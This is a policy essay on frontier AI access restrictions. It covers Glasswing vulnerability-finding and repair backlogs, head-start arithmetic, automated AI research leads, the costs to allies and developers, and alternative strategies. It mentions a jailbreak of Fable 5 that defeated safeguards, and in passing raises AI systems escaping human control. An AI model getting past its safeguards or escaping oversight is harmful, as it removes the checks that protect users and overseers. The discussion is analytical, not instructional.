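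The security company VulnCheck gives a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. Its numbers come from a separate ledger that Anthropic publishes, which has differed from the dashboard for months. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger showed 202 fixes in September while the dashboard showed 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in the following eight weeks, but even at that rate they would need over three years to clear the existing backlog.

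Neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* in response to VulnCheck. These repairs could be the larger part of the benefit. Outsiders can't check them, and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

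Many of the reported flaws may not matter much. Outside firms hired by Anthropic confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they reviewed were real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities. They rated another six as low severity. Curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so other projects probably have more serious flaws left to find. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

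VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time, so the figure can't be used to judge whether the head start worked.

### Why repair is slow

Finding flaws is now easier than checking them. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the repair is usually quick. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also has a backlog. In October it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers.

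Anthropic responded by sending thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them, which leaves the checking to volunteers. GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the sorting first, and their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. That is more than three times the number of Anthropic-reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November. For many organisations, then, having staff who can make the repairs matters more than having the most powerful model.

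The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every T days, the share left after a head start of h days is 2^(−h/T).

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Left after 93 days | Left after 186 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90 days | 49% | 24% |
| One year | 84% | 70% |

Extending the head start from three months to six most helps defenders who repair flaws at a moderate pace. Fast defenders hardly need the extra time, and slow ones benefit only modestly. A slow defender gains more from faster repair than from a longer head start. Cutting the time it takes to fix half its flaws from a year to 90 days leaves 49% unfixed after 93 days, while doubling the head start to 186 days leaves 70%.

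A head start in fixing software flaws protects only the computers whose owners install the patch in time, and installing a patch can take longer than writing it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own use. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, largely because their owners still hadn't installed the patch.

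Delay also protects less against adversaries who are already good at hacking. CEPA counts at least four other countries with abilities equal or close to those of the United States. An AI model may let their agencies attack more targets with fewer people, but they can break into networks without one. Criminals with little skill gain more from the model, so keeping it from them for three months prevents more harm.

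The government could use the time better than it has. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, in 2027 (Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026)). Ferren wants the government to pay for defenders' access to AI instead, and to test industrial control systems that get little attention. He worries that developers will stop subsidising this work once they answer to shareholders.

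### Could a lead of months become permanent?

Some supporters care more about what happens when AI can do AI research than about software flaws. In an early 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei argued that AI systems will eventually help make smarter AI systems, so a temporary lead could become a durable one. On this view, a three-month lead could justify almost any sacrifice.

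Suppose the leader automates its research and triples its pace. Once it has made the progress that would have taken nine months at the old pace, its better AI triples the pace again. A rival follows the same path three months later.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap, in months of work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
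| 6 | 36 | 9 | 27 |

The rival is always three months behind, but the difference between the two countries' models grows ninefold. Faster research therefore gives the leader a much bigger advantage during those three months, but doesn't by itself make the lead last longer. The lead lasts if the leader uses that advantage to stop the rival, for example by disabling its data centres, or if the rival has too few chips to follow the same path. If progress later slows for everyone, the rival catches up.

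Evidence from 2026 shows that agents already do a lot of research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested whether models can choose good experiments. On eight research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

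Inventing new methods has been harder. Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Newer models have overtaken the ones in Epoch's test, so these results may not hold for long.

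The work that AI can't yet do limits how much it can speed up research. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. Experiments also need chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The need for chips limits how fast the leader can go, but it limits a rival with a tenth as many even more, so automation could make America's advantage in chips more valuable.

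A rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to sabotage the leader first, or to steal its methods. Being seen pursuing a lasting lead therefore becomes more dangerous as the argument for one becomes more convincing.

This argument depends mostly on protecting the weights and methods, and only a little on controlling customers' access, because a developer can use its automated researcher internally without selling it to anyone. API restrictions do matter if Chinese developers would otherwise use the same model to speed up their own research.

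### Who pays

Barring users in China costs American developers relatively little now, because they already refuse those customers, but barring all foreigners would cost far more. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly sales, two-fifths of them abroad, would lose about $1 billion in revenue if it had no foreign customers for 18 days. During the June shutdown, Anthropic could still sell its older models, which limited its losses, but it lost American as well as foreign sales of its two newest ones. American technology companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and losing foreign customers would make it harder to earn that back.

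Cutting off foreign access also hurts defenders. Krikorian objected to the June order on the grounds that the shortage is of people and tools to repair software, and that cutting off foreign access does nothing to help the people doing the repairs. Ferren points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so an order that takes a security tool away from a Japanese utility can leave American forces less safe.

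A restriction on foreign persons can slow the American developers it is meant to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are exempt as citizens or permanent residents, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they conclude that such a ban locks out most of these companies' own engineers. But losing even a minority could set a laboratory back. A laboratory that worked 20% more slowly for a year would lose 2.4 months of progress, which is most of the current lead over open-weight models.

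Foreign competitors took advantage of the June order. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published one built on Alibaba's Qwen within days of the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these responses to American policy. The marketing may have been, but Rio must have started work on its model earlier, because planning, training and testing one takes more than two days. Slower adoption of American systems is a real risk, as the allies' search for fallbacks shows, but nobody has yet measured how much of it the order caused.

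Restrictions also give power to the few who decide on access and the few who have it. The Stimson Center worries that companies and agencies will control both the most capable AI and the information needed to judge their decisions. The interests of these companies and agencies can conflict with those of other users. An intelligence agency with early access to a model, for example, learns which flaws the model can find and may prefer to exploit them before anyone repairs them, as the NSA did with the flaw behind WannaCry. The agency would then use some of the time gained for defence to carry out attacks.

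### Will the restrictions last?

Past restrictions have lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Restriction | Whom it kept out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese buyers | Still in force, with many changes |
| OpenAI's stricter country block, July 2024 | Users in China, Russia and other unlisted countries | Still in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Adversaries, with limits on most other countries | Four months, before most of it took effect |
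| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | In practice, everyone | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Everyone except about 20 organisations | About two weeks |

The restrictions aimed mainly at adversaries have lasted for years, while the ones that affected allies or Americans ended quickly. Five cases don't prove much, and officials may have meant the last two to be short. But the pattern makes sense, because American software companies have much more support in Congress than Chinese users, who also can't vote in American elections.

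Political support for restrictions can change quickly. In mid-June, David Sacks defended the order on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, he wrote that Trump had been right to favour innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Competition adds to the pressure against them, because American developers constantly overtake each other and one that has to wait for approval can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

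The administration itself wants other countries to build on American AI, and its AI Action Plan promised to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape", as the R Street Institute notes. The think tank still expects the June order to be used again, because it gives any later administration a precedent.

In May 2026, a month before the order, Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* gave the main argument for expecting tighter control. He expects access to the best models to become scarce for three reasons. Models are getting more dangerous, and developers have to stop rivals from copying them. Computing power is short, so serving each new customer leaves less for others. And once officials control access for security reasons, they will be tempted to use that control in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

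Leicht's point about computing answers the common objection that AI keeps getting cheaper. Last year's abilities get cheaper, but the newest model may cost more to run than the one before. If chips are scarce, Washington could also give American companies first claim on the best models, as some in Congress wanted to do with chips.

Events since May have partly proved Leicht right, including the June order, the crackdown on copying and the small first release of GPT-6 Cyber. In November Commerce tightened its chip rules, which BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip sales to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). But Fable 5 returned to general sale, and Anthropic introduced the public and restricted versions of its 5.2 model together.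 Only access to the most dangerous abilities has narrowed, and there is little sign yet that a chip shortage is shutting foreign customers out.

Leicht predicts that control will continue, but he does not predict that it will favour allies. Even if he is right, the strategy may not give allies the privileged access that its supporters promised. A Japanese bank, for example, might have to wait behind American companies for computing power, or until a trade dispute is over.

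### What critics would do instead

Most critics accept that the leading developers have a useful head start, but they disagree about how much to spend on extending it.

| Alternative | Main measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Toner's adaptation | Short delays, forecasts of dangerous abilities, urgent preparation | Preparation takes no longer than the delay |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience | Better defences everywhere, few limits on models | Defenders benefit from AI at least as much as attackers |
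| Graylin and Rosenwasser's openness | Worldwide access, with binding rules at home | Safeguards work without excluding countries |
| Agreement with China | Shared limits on the most dangerous uses and releases | Both governments want limits and can check each other |

Before the current dispute, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called adaptation a crucial complement to restricting what models can do. Toner would keep the strongest models private for a while, so she and the supporters of a temporary head start disagree mostly about emphasis. She admits that her approach could fail if several threats arrive within a few years, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

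Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more suspicious of restrictions. They argue that because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a government serious about blocking access to dangerous abilities would have to control published weights, then ordinary API access, and perhaps research itself. They would rather fund better defences in schools, hospitals and power grids. Their main precedent is software that automatically searches for flaws, which has been freely available for years, far outperforms unaided people, and has greatly helped defenders.

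The Glasswing figures are a problem for this argument too. Because repairs are slow, a head start may not achieve much, but defenders may also struggle to cope if attackers get the same model at once. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a short restriction might help and that the federal government is bad at the kind of coordination they recommend. Their plan therefore depends on the government getting better at ordinary policymaking soon.

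Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They point to China, where developers had registered more than 700 models with the government by the end of 2025 and must pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public. That shows a government can review models without stopping its industry. But testing before release can't guarantee that safeguards will hold, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. Under this plan, users in every country could exploit a failure.

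An agreement with China could stop Chinese companies from publishing their most dangerous models, which no American restriction can do. The two countries have a common interest in keeping such models from terrorists and criminals. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members have been studying whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by these groups.

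Official talks have produced little detail so far. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account said that AI should stay under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

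A useful agreement would have to specify which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and how each side could test the other's models. China has drafted export controls on weights, so it may be preparing the legal means to carry out its part. Washington would have to decide what to offer in return. The obvious candidates are chips and access to American models, which the strategy is meant to withhold.
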